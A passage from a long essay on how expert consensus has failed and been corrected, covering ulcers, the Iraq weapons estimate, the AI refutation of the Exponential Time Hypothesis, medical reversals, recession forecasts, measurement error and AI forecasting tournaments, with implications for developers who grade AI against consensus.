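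Researchers settled the matter by removing the bacteria and seeing whether ulcers returned. In a 1988 trial by Marshall and colleagues, ulcers came back within a year in 84 percent of patients who still had the bacteria and 21 percent of those who had lost them. Because this comparison grouped patients by whether treatment had cleared the bacteria, the groups could have differed in other ways. An Austrian trial published in 1993 avoided that problem by randomly assigning about a hundred patients to antibiotics or placebo, with both groups also taking an acid-reducing drug. Ulcers recurred in 8 percent of the antibiotic group and 86 percent of the placebo group.

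In February 1994, eleven years after the first letters about *Helicobacter pylori*, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carry the bacterium. Much of that delay would have occurred even if every gastroenterologist had been open-minded, because researchers first had to find drugs that reliably killed the bacteria and then follow patients for a year in each trial.

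### The estimate of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which they had written in about three weeks. Its key judgments were that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The agencies had high confidence that the chemical and biological weapons existed.

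The agencies disagreed about some things. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear program, and the Energy Department's experts thought that aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for enriching uranium. But no agency dissented from the central judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Readers who saw the disputes in the text could conclude that the agencies had tested each other's views, even though they had all started from the belief that Iraq had these weapons. The retailer's evaluators similarly argued about prices but were unanimous about staff.

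United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited several hundred sites before the invasion in March 2003. They found no stockpiles. Many US officials took this as evidence that Iraq was good at hiding weapons, as it had been in the early 1990s. Under that assumption, inspectors are just as likely to find an empty warehouse if the weapons exist as if they don't, so finding more empty warehouses gives no reason to doubt that the weapons exist.

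After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, with more than a thousand staff, searched sites, read documents and questioned Iraqi scientists. Its first leader, David Kay, told the Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong". In its main report that September, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991, although Saddam Hussein hoped to resume such work once sanctions were lifted. The group did find some old chemical shells.

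In March 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported that U.S. intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Analysts in different agencies shared the assumption that Iraq had these weapons, which was reasonable given its history of deception. But they had in effect demanded proof that the weapons did not exist, accepting reports that fit the assumption and explaining away contrary evidence.

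The agencies also shared sources. The judgment about biological weapons relied almost entirely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who told German intelligence a false story. Several agencies repeated it, but this added no evidence. In judging chemical weapons, analysts made the subtler error of reading satellite pictures as showing increased activity at suspected sites, when the United States had also begun photographing those sites more often and may simply have been seeing more of what was already happening.

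The political scientist Robert Jervis reviewed these inquiries in 2006 and partly disagreed with them. He thought the agencies were at fault more for their confidence than for their conclusion, which was the most plausible reading of the evidence at the time. In his view, better analysts would have been less certain and would have said how little direct evidence they had, but they would probably still have thought that Iraq had the weapons.

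### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The fourth case concerns a puzzle called satisfiability, or SAT. The puzzle has variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions on them, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". The task is to find out whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. In the version called 3-SAT, each condition mentions at most three variables.

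Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Ryan Williams, a theorist at MIT, explains a simple way to reduce this in an interview with Peterman (*MIT Complexity Theorist*). A condition with three variables rules out one of their eight possible settings, so a program can set three variables at a time and try seven settings instead of eight. The number of steps then grows by a factor of about 1.91 (the cube root of 7) per variable instead of 2.

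Theorists kept lowering this factor. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that brought it down to 1.618. By 2018 the best method that uses no random choices had reached about 1.328, according to Seto's history of these records in *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*. With that factor, a problem with 100 variables takes about two trillion steps.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that this progress has to stop somewhere above 1. Under ETH, there is a number c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The strong version, SETH, concerns conditions with more than three variables. Under SETH, the best possible factor approaches 2 as the permitted length of the conditions grows, so trying everything becomes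 nearly the best one can do.

Both are stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means only that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. ETH implies P ≠ NP, so nobody can consistently be more confident of ETH than of P ≠ NP.

### What theorists believed about it

Theorists built many results on the two hypotheses. For instance, if SETH held, several textbook algorithms for everyday tasks, such as comparing two strings of text, could not be substantially improved. Williams told Peterman that this was one reason to believe SETH, because it "makes a convenient worldview" in which the known algorithms are the best possible.

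Around 2024, Bill Gasarch drafted a post for the blog *Computational Complexity* that called the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) "widely believed". He gave two reasons: many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, and it was his own opinion. He conceded that ETH lacked the kind of theorem that supports P ≠ NP, which shows that a fast algorithm for SAT would also solve every other problem in a very large class. He published the draft unchanged after the refutation, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026).

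In 2019 Williams published numerical estimates for a list of open questions, which Seto reproduces. AI systems have since settled three of the four questions shown here.

| Statement | Williams's probability that it is true | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 80 percent | open |
| ETH | 70 percent | false |
| SETH | 25 percent | false |
| Randomness helps programs with very little memory (L ≠ RL) | 5 percent | false |

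In the best-known published estimate, Williams gave ETH a 30 percent chance of being false and expected SETH to be false. But in undated slides for a talk, *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, he calls disbelief in SETH "the minority opinion" and adds that the chance of being proved wrong in his lifetime is nil. Seto also disbelieved SETH and admitted to having no real grounds for it.

Colleagues noticed when someone had more doubts than they did. Williams told Peterman that he had first put the probability that P ≠ NP at about 75 percent, then raised it to 80 after his former classmate Scott Aaronson protested. Fortnow, writing on the Computational Complexity blog in 2018, thought the remaining 20 percent was still "nearly 20% too high." The probability someone publishes is therefore not always the one they privately believe. If everyone had adjusted their numbers this way, a developer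 who collected them would have seen less disagreement than there really was.

Gasarch's polls of theorists on P ≠ NP show another way a consensus can look stronger than it is. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (Hemaspaandra and Gasarch) reports that the share who believed P ≠ NP rose from 61 percent in 2002 to 83 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019. But 22 percent of respondents in 2002 said they did not know, and nobody gave that answer in 2019, when the poll had moved to an online form. Among those who took a side, the share barely changed, at 87, 91 and 88 percent.

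Still, dissent from the hypotheses was respectable. Seto won a public research grant for a project whose stated aim, in its title, was to refute SETH. Impagliazzo used to remind Williams that SETH's proposers had deliberately called it a hypothesis rather than a conjecture because they wanted people to think about it. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident of SETH, though he did not expect anyone to disprove it soon.

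Williams also found it useful to doubt SETH while it was still unrefuted. His attempts to refute it failed, sometimes completely, but they gave him ideas that solved other problems, including one that theorists had considered notorious. A training method that penalized every attempt to refute SETH would have discouraged that work as well.

### The refutation

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted ETH. The algorithm decides 3-SAT, and the versions with longer conditions of any fixed length, in about

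2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps for some constant C, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows. However small a number c one picks, the exponent therefore eventually falls below cn, which is what ETH says cannot happen. SETH falls with it, because SETH implies ETH.

Anthropic released its own refutation shortly afterward. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a further simplification.

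Only a proof, not a computer experiment, could have exposed the error. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the best version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Someone who tested the algorithm on real puzzles would therefore have found it as slow as ETH predicts.

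OpenAI published a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Before people read an ordinary proof, they have to decide whether it deserves their time, based partly on whether they believe the conclusion. Williams learned this with an earlier result of his own, which showed that computations can run in far less memory than theorists had thought. He suspected a mistake for a long time and sent the paper to two trusted colleagues. One would not read past the abstract. The other took a long time and began to believe the result because of a footnote.

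Lean's checker applies the same rules to a proof whether or not its conclusion is popular. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, since the checker would also accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement, but this is a much smaller task than checking the argument. Szeider checked the statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH.

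Bayes' rule shows why the reader's earlier belief stops mattering. Suppose, for illustration, that a human reviewer is ten times as likely to approve a correct refutation as a flawed one, and that the ratio for a machine check, including the reading of the formal statement, is a million.

| Reader's confidence in ETH beforehand | Probability that ETH is false after the reviewer approves | After the machine check |
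|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 81 percent | over 99.99 percent |
| 99 percent | 9 percent | 99.99 percent |

The two readers still disagree when they have only the reviewer's approval, though both are reasoning correctly. The machine check resolves their disagreement. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote that it was safe to assume ETH was "toast", though he had not checked the proof himself. OpenAI had arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams, two of whom had proposed the hypothesis, to organize a study of the proof. Their *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* invited colleagues to join in.

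Peer review can also fail by accepting a flawed argument for a conclusion that experts already believe. Nearly all theorists accept that P ≠ NP, and a journal article claimed to prove it by showing that SAT needs close to exhaustive search. In 2025 Allender and Williams objected, in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, that the argument made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

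Fortnow notes that the refutation removes the support for results derived from ETH, but that those results may still be true. The algorithm gives no new results for other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, and P versus NP remains open.

### A move that experts doubted

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals almost never play at that stage. Commentators wondered whether the move was a mistake. According to AlphaGo's model of human play, the chance that a person would choose it was about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to admire the move.

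The win is evidence that the move was good, but not proof, because a player can win despite a bad move. In the fourth game, after an unexpected move by Lee, AlphaGo again made moves that the commentators thought were mistakes. This time the commentators were right, and AlphaGo lost. An observer who had learned from move 37 in the second game to trust any move that looked strange would have wrongly trusted these.

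### How the checks differed

The checks varied in how long they took and in how much room they left for the belief to influence the result.

| Belief | What settled it | Time | Where judgment could still enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing extra heartbeats saves lives | Deaths on drug and on placebo | about 2 years from the trial's start | almost nowhere in counting deaths |
| Acid, not infection, causes ulcers | Recurrence after antibiotics removed the bacteria | 11 years from the first letters to the official panel | in reading biopsies and examining ulcers |
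| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons | A search of the country after the invasion | about 2 years from the estimate to the main report | in deciding when the search was thorough enough |
| ETH | A machine-checked proof | 27 years from the hypothesis to the refutation, then days | in confirming what the formal statement means |

The heart trial exposed the mistake because the investigators counted deaths. If they had compared the number of extra heartbeats in each group instead, the drugs would have looked clearly effective, and the trial would have seemed to confirm the experts' belief. An external anchor has to measure the outcome people care about, not the substitute that experts prefer.

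Ulcer researchers had to find the bacteria, infect a volunteer and cure patients, because none of these was enough evidence on its own. By removing the bacteria, they could tell whether the infection caused ulcers or merely accompanied them, which further observation could not have shown.

A search can prove that weapons exist by finding them, but finding none only makes their absence more likely. The Survey Group overcame this limit with documents and interviews that explained when and why Iraq had destroyed its stockpile. Without that explanation, people convinced that the weapons existed could have kept saying that the searchers had missed them. This check was also by far the most costly, and nobody would have chosen it just to grade an estimate.

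A proof is unusual in being much harder to find than to check. The refutation of ETH took 27 years to find and very little time to check. With the heart drugs, it was easy to suggest that they might kill patients but hard to find out whether they did. Most strategic advice, including the retailer's contrary plan, is also easier to propose than to test.

### Choosing cases with hindsight

All four cases are here because the experts turned out to be wrong. They show that consensus errors occur among capable people in serious fields, but cases chosen this way cannot show how often. This selection also makes dissenters look wiser than they usually are.

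A history of expert error leaves out the conjectures that were confirmed, and the events around ETH give some idea of what is missing. Gasarch listed four favorite hardness assumptions that AI systems settled that autumn. Three were false, including ETH. The other two concerned finding three numbers that add up to zero and finding the shortest routes between all points in a network, and *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both. The fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI also both proved VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for algebraic calculations (Gasarch, *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Theorists had long expected that answer.

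Even a complete list of these results would include only questions that AI systems managed to settle. OpenAI's release in early October covered 372 open problems, and its AI had solved fewer than 10 percent of those it attempted, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Expert opinion may be right more or less often on the rest. A single clever algorithm can also refute a belief that no algorithm is fast enough, while confirming that belief requires an argument about every possible algorithm. Williams told Peterman that surprises in his field nearly always come from new algorithms. Refutations may therefore arrive sooner than confirmations, which would make the experts' early record look worse than their final one.

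Errors that nobody has exposed are also missing from the table, and they probably differ from the ones in it. The harm from the heart drugs was large enough to show up among 1,500 patients. If the drugs had raised the death rate by only a tenth, from 3.5 to 3.85 percent, a trial would have needed about 45,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Nobody would have run such a large trial of drugs that everyone believed in, and doctors might still be prescribing them.

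Each of these beliefs also had doubters. Some cardiologists were unsure enough to want a trial, and a few theorists spent years trying to refute SETH. When everyone holds a belief, nobody has a reason to test it. The best-documented consensus errors are therefore likely to come from fields with at least a few dissenters, where there is some disagreement for counterbalancing and adjustment to draw on. Errors that every evaluator shares are likely to be underrepresented.

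Hindsight also makes the early warnings look clearer than they were. In the lorcainide trial, nine patients died with the drug and one without it. But among a thousand trials of that size with harmless drugs, about eight would show an excess of deaths at least that large by chance. In 1980 nobody could have known whether chance explained this one. The researchers could still have published the result, so that others could combine it with their own.

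Most people who contradict a consensus are mistaken, including some who are later right about something else. Williams wrote in his slides that in 1998, as a student, he thought he had proved that P equals NP. The mathematician Gerhard Woeginger kept a public list that grew to 116 attempts to settle the question. About half claimed that P equals NP, which most experts believe is false, and experts accepted none of the 116 as a solution.

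Even a good reviewer who takes claims against the consensus seriously will accept mostly wrong ones if few of them are correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 such claims are correct, and the reviewer accepts 90 percent of the correct ones and rejects 90 percent of the wrong ones. The reviewer then accepts 18 correct claims and 98 wrong ones, so an accepted claim has only a 16 percent chance of being right. Someone who rejects all 1,000 without reading them makes 20 mistakes, compared with the reviewer's 100, but misses every case in this section. A proof checker such as Lean would accept correct formal proofs and almost no wrong ones, but it can only be used on claims that someone is able to prove.

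## How often consensus fails on questions that were later resolved

Measuring how often experts are wrong requires collecting questions without regard to how they were resolved and counting the failures. Researchers have done this for medical treatments, economic forecasts, physical constants and predictions about technology. The failure rates they found range from about 12 percent to 97 percent, and much of the difference comes from how they chose the questions and what they counted as a failure.

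### Medical practices that failed a trial

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested a practice that doctors already used. In 146 of the 363 (40 percent), the practice was no better than a lesser treatment, a result the paper calls a medical reversal. Another 138 (38 percent) confirmed the practice, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive.

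A later study, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez et al., 2019), covered 3,017 randomized trials in three leading journals. Of these, 1,644 tested established practices, and 415 of those went against the practice. The researchers then looked for reviews that combined all the trials of each practice, and dropped 19 cases in which a review contradicted the single trial. That left 396 reversals, or 24 percent of the trials of established practices. The paper reports 13 percent because it divides by all 3,017 trials, including 1,373 of treatments that doctors were not yet using.

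Reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals. For the other 187, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist. Counting only the confirmed reversals also gives 13 percent, but as a share of the trials of established practices.

These figures don't measure the share of established medicine that doesn't work, because researchers choose which practices to test and probably prefer those they doubt. Suppose 100 of 1,000 established practices are useless, and researchers test 40 of these and 60 of the 900 useful ones. If every trial gets the right answer, 40 percent of the tested practices will fail, although only 10 percent of all practices are useless. Editors may widen the gap, since the failure of a common treatment is bigger news than its success. But confidence in a treatment can also keep it from being tested, and some cardiologists were confident enough in the heart drugs that proved deadly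 to oppose testing them.

Trial results can also be wrong. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a trial against a practice if it failed to show a benefit, but a trial with too few patients can miss a real benefit.

The counts also mix shared beliefs with disputed ones. A practice counted as "established" if guidelines recommended it or if evidence showed that doctors used it outside trials, even occasionally. A treatment that half of specialists distrusted could therefore count the same as one they all endorsed.

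### Recessions that the average forecast missed

Economists forecast growth every year, whether or not a recession seems likely, so using their forecasts avoids the problem of choosing doubtful questions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) used all the available forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014, covering 1,306 combinations of country and year. Output fell in 153 of them. The private forecasts came from Consensus Economics, a company that averages individual forecasters' predictions, and the official ones came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

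| When forecasters made the forecast | Recessions missed, private average | Recessions missed, IMF | False alarms, private average | False alarms, IMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 of 153 | 147 of 153 | 8 | 14 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 136 | 18 | 11 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 72 | 27 | 24 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 40 | 33 | 27 |

In the first row, the average private forecast was wrong about whether output would fall in 156 of the 1,306 cases, or 12 percent, but it was wrong 97 percent of the time in years when a recession came. Always predicting growth would have produced 153 mistakes, three fewer than the forecasters made.

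If a developer had used the consensus to score economic advice, advice to prepare for a recession would have scored badly in almost every year when it was correct. A developer who knew only that the consensus was right 88 percent of the time might not expect this.

An and colleagues remark that averaging probably removes many of the biases of individual forecasters. For recession years, the averaged forecasts made the previous April still had an average error of 5.85 percentage points of growth. The IMF's average error was also 5.85 points, so combining the two sources would not have reduced the error.

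Unforeseeable currency or debt crises don't seem to explain the missed recessions, because the results hardly changed when An and colleagues left out recessions that followed such crises. Excessive optimism doesn't seem to explain them either, because forecasters also missed booms. Even in December of a boom year, their forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. Forecasters seem to start near normal growth and move away from it too slowly in either direction. They may lack the information to do better, or they may have more to lose from a false alarm than to gain from a correct one.

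However, a missed recession does not prove that anyone held a false belief. A forecaster who sees a 30 percent chance of recession may sensibly forecast growth and publish the same number as one who sees no danger. Readers could tell the two apart only if the forecasters also stated their probabilities.

### Physical constants outside their error bars

Physicists publish an error bar with each measured value to show how uncertain they are. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of constants such as the speed of light with newer, more precise ones. They counted how often the new value lay more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old value. This would have happened about 2 percent of the time if physicists had judged their errors correctly, but new values often fell outside the old error bars. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light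 agreed on a value 17 kilometers per second below today's accepted value.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, did a much larger study, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. A quantity qualified if it had at least five independent measurements with stated uncertainties. Bailey compared the measurements of each quantity in pairs, using

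z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two values and u₁ and u₂ their stated uncertainties. If the uncertainties are right and the errors follow a normal distribution, z should exceed 2 in 4.6 percent of pairs. For seven physical constants with 320 measurements between them, it exceeded 2 in 22 percent of pairs. It exceeded 5 in 7.8 percent, when the expected rate is less than one in a million. Measurements of the strength of gravity, which are notoriously inconsistent, account for part of this. In medicine the share of pairs above 2 was 18 percent, and in nuclear and particle physics 16 percent.

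The calculation misses shared errors, just as measuring disagreement between evaluators does. An error that both measurements share cancels when one value is subtracted from the other, so two values from the late 1930s that were both 17 kilometers per second too low would have counted as agreeing. The 22 percent includes only failures that show up as disagreement, and shared errors are additional.

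The data contain signs of such errors. Physics measurements agree better when they were published close together in time, which Bailey attributes to shared expectations or shared methods. In another part of the study, laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results, and their values differed by more than two standard uncertainties in 35 percent of pairs. Much of that work was in fields such as toxicology and food testing, so the higher rate may come from the subject as well as from the blind conditions.

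Bailey's example of an error that nobody had thought of comes from the Large Electron Positron collider, a particle accelerator. For its first five years, physicists measuring the mass of the Z boson, a particle, did not know that local trains were affecting the result. Current from the electric railway leaked into the ground and flowed through the accelerator's vacuum pipe, which changed the magnetic field. Repeating the measurement at the same machine would not have exposed the error. Physicists found it after improving the monitoring of the magnets.

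### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its questions were less familiar than those about recessions and physical constants, which have long records. The participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting contests. From June to October they made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their numbers, with rewards for accuracy and for persuading others.

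By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. For the AI questions, the table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests general academic knowledge, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | What happened |
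|---|---|---|---|
| AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent | gold-level score in July 2025 |
| Score that AI reached on MATH | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent | reached |
| Score that AI reached on MMLU | 7.2 percent | 25 percent | reached |
| Score that AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent | reached |
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
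| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tons | 0.60 million tons | 0.01 million tons |

Both groups erred in the same direction on the gold medal. Any ordinary weighted average of their forecasts lies between 2.3 and 8.6 percent, so reweighting the groups could not have made the medal look likely. An average of even 50 percent would have required a weight of about 7.6 on the experts and about −6.6 on the superforecasters.

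The experts were closer than the superforecasters on all four AI questions, but on hydrogen and carbon capture both groups were too optimistic, and the experts more so. A milder rule based on the AI results, which moves the superforecasters' number past the experts' number, would therefore have increased the error on hydrogen and carbon capture. A general instruction to expect faster technical progress would also have failed there.

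These figures describe whole groups, and individual participants varied. In hindsight, one could give more weight to the participants who thought the medal was more likely, but in 2022 nobody knew whose forecasts would be more accurate.

Outcomes with a 2.3 percent chance do sometimes happen, so one of them alone is weak evidence of a shared error. If the four AI outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' forecasts a chance of about 2 in 1,000. But all four depended on how fast AI models improved in general, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Similarly, nine AI judges that make similar errors can provide only as much information as two independent judges.

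The two groups were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of the educated public did far worse. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so individual errors were large and taking the median removed much of them. Even so, the medians did not reliably beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend. Individual forecasters did worse than that formula and worse than one that predicted no change. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly.

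### Forecasts for 2025 that came close

People do not always underestimate AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most heard about the survey through the newsletter or social media posts of its organizer, AI Digest.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
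| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to software | 55 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench, computer security tasks | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
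| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4 percent | 2 percent | about 0.6 percent |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one, and too low on two, including Cybench, where it was 20 points too low. This is a much better record than the tournament's, but the forecasters had an easier task because they looked about one year ahead instead of nearly three and had already seen AI models improve quickly. They were also an unusual group, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The survey cannot separate the effect of the shorter horizon from the effect of recruiting enthusiasts.

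Even this group put revenue at about half of what it became. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which relied on a number for OpenAI from August 2024. By December the three companies' revenue rate was already about $6.4 billion, so everyone who multiplied the survey's figure by an expected growth rate started from the same mistake. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

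A different set of experts did poorly on a similar question in a survey that ended on December 20, 2025. The median expert expected AI to solve 14 percent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, about five years ahead of the median forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test had only 15 problems, so that score amounts to five correct solutions.

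The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the same panel has since raised its estimate of AI's impact by 2040. Between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026, the estimate rose by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters. We would expect this if both groups were correcting a shared error, but good forecasters would also move in the same direction if they saw the same new evidence.

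### Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems

The panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute set up in 2025 to collect forecasts from the kind of people governments consult. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). One of its early questions concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, without AI.

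In August and September 2025, 277 of the experts estimated the probability that AI would solve one of these problems or substantially assist in solving it. Their median estimates were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, according to the panel's report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

On November 20, 2026, about 14 months after the survey closed, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of one of the seven problems, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof, which is written in Lean, with Anthropic's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, after several independent checks, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library,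 Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

It might seem that the forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were badly wrong, but the panelists were answering a different question. For the survey, a problem is solved when the Clay Institute declares it solved. A superforecaster, Dan Mayland, lists the institute's three conditions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*:

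1. a qualifying outlet has published the solution;
2. at least two years have passed since publication;
3. mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution.

If a journal publishes the Riemann proof in 2027, the institute can recognize it in 2029 at the earliest. The question about 2027 will therefore resolve as "no", although the proof already exists. The question about 2030 could resolve as "yes" or "no". For the Poincaré conjecture, the award came more than seven years after publication, and the same delay would put recognition of the Riemann proof in 2034.

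This gap also affects who gets credit for accuracy. Mayland read the rules and gave a 2 percent probability for 2027. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better.

| Forecast for 2027 | Score if the institute's decision counts | Score if the proof itself counts |
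|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 2 percent | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| Median expert, 10 percent | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| A hypothetical forecaster, 60 percent | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Under the official resolution, Mayland scores well because he understood the prize rules, while the hypothetical forecaster scores badly despite having the better estimate of when the proof would come. Mayland expected much faster progress than most of the panel, with 40 percent by 2030 and 80 percent by 2040, so his low number for 2027 is weak evidence of his view of AI.

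The median of 20 percent for 2030 is hard to interpret for the same reason. One panelist might have reached 20 percent by combining a 40 percent chance of a proof in time with a 50 percent chance that the institute would act quickly enough, while another might have ignored the rules and estimated only the chance of a proof. Many panelists with low forecasts did mention the two-year wait in their written reasons.

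The forecast for 2040 is a better test, because a two-year wait matters much less over 15 years. If the chance of success were the same every year, a 60 percent chance by 2040 would imply only a 7 or 8 percent chance of a proof within the first 14 months. The median expert was therefore probably surprised by the date. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30 percent even for 2040. Some doubted that AI could do creative mathematics. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about these problems.

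Balancing the panel by profession would have changed little, because Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. But individuals disagreed widely. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50 percent chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10 percent or less, so the panel included dissenters, unlike the retailer's unanimous pool.

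In 2025, it would have been hard to tell that those dissenters were the better judges. Many of them relied on the head of Google DeepMind's statement that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Reporters later identified that problem as a question about fluid flow. The Riemann proof concerned a different problem and came from a different company. An evaluator who checked the dissenters' reasoning might well have marked it down for trusting a corporate announcement.

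Other questions about the same achievement have different rules. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI system "operating independently" to solve the problem and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters' median prediction was December 2035. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided Claude's approach until near the end. The proof may therefore never count for the Metaculus question, even after a journal publishes it.

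AI models can be unanimous on such questions too. In Opper's undated demonstration, *Will an LLM solve any Millennium Math problem before 2035?*, all six models voted no. They gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether they rated a solution as unlikely or nearly impossible.

### What resolved questions cannot calibrate

It is unclear which rate from these records a developer should use to estimate the chance that the retailer's belief about price cuts is false. Medical reversals give 13, 24 or 40 percent depending on how they are counted, and the recession forecasts give 12 or 97 percent from the same data. A rate for the retail trade would require a list of the trade's beliefs, a fair way to choose which to test, and trials of each one chosen.

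Resolved questions are also limited to those whose answers someone could define in advance and measure within a few years. When the institute scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, the other 134 were still open. Suppose a group had been right on 30 of the 38. Its final record could be anywhere from 17 percent correct, if it is wrong on every open question, to 95 percent, if it is right on all of them. Narrowing that range requires assuming that the open questions resemble the resolved ones.

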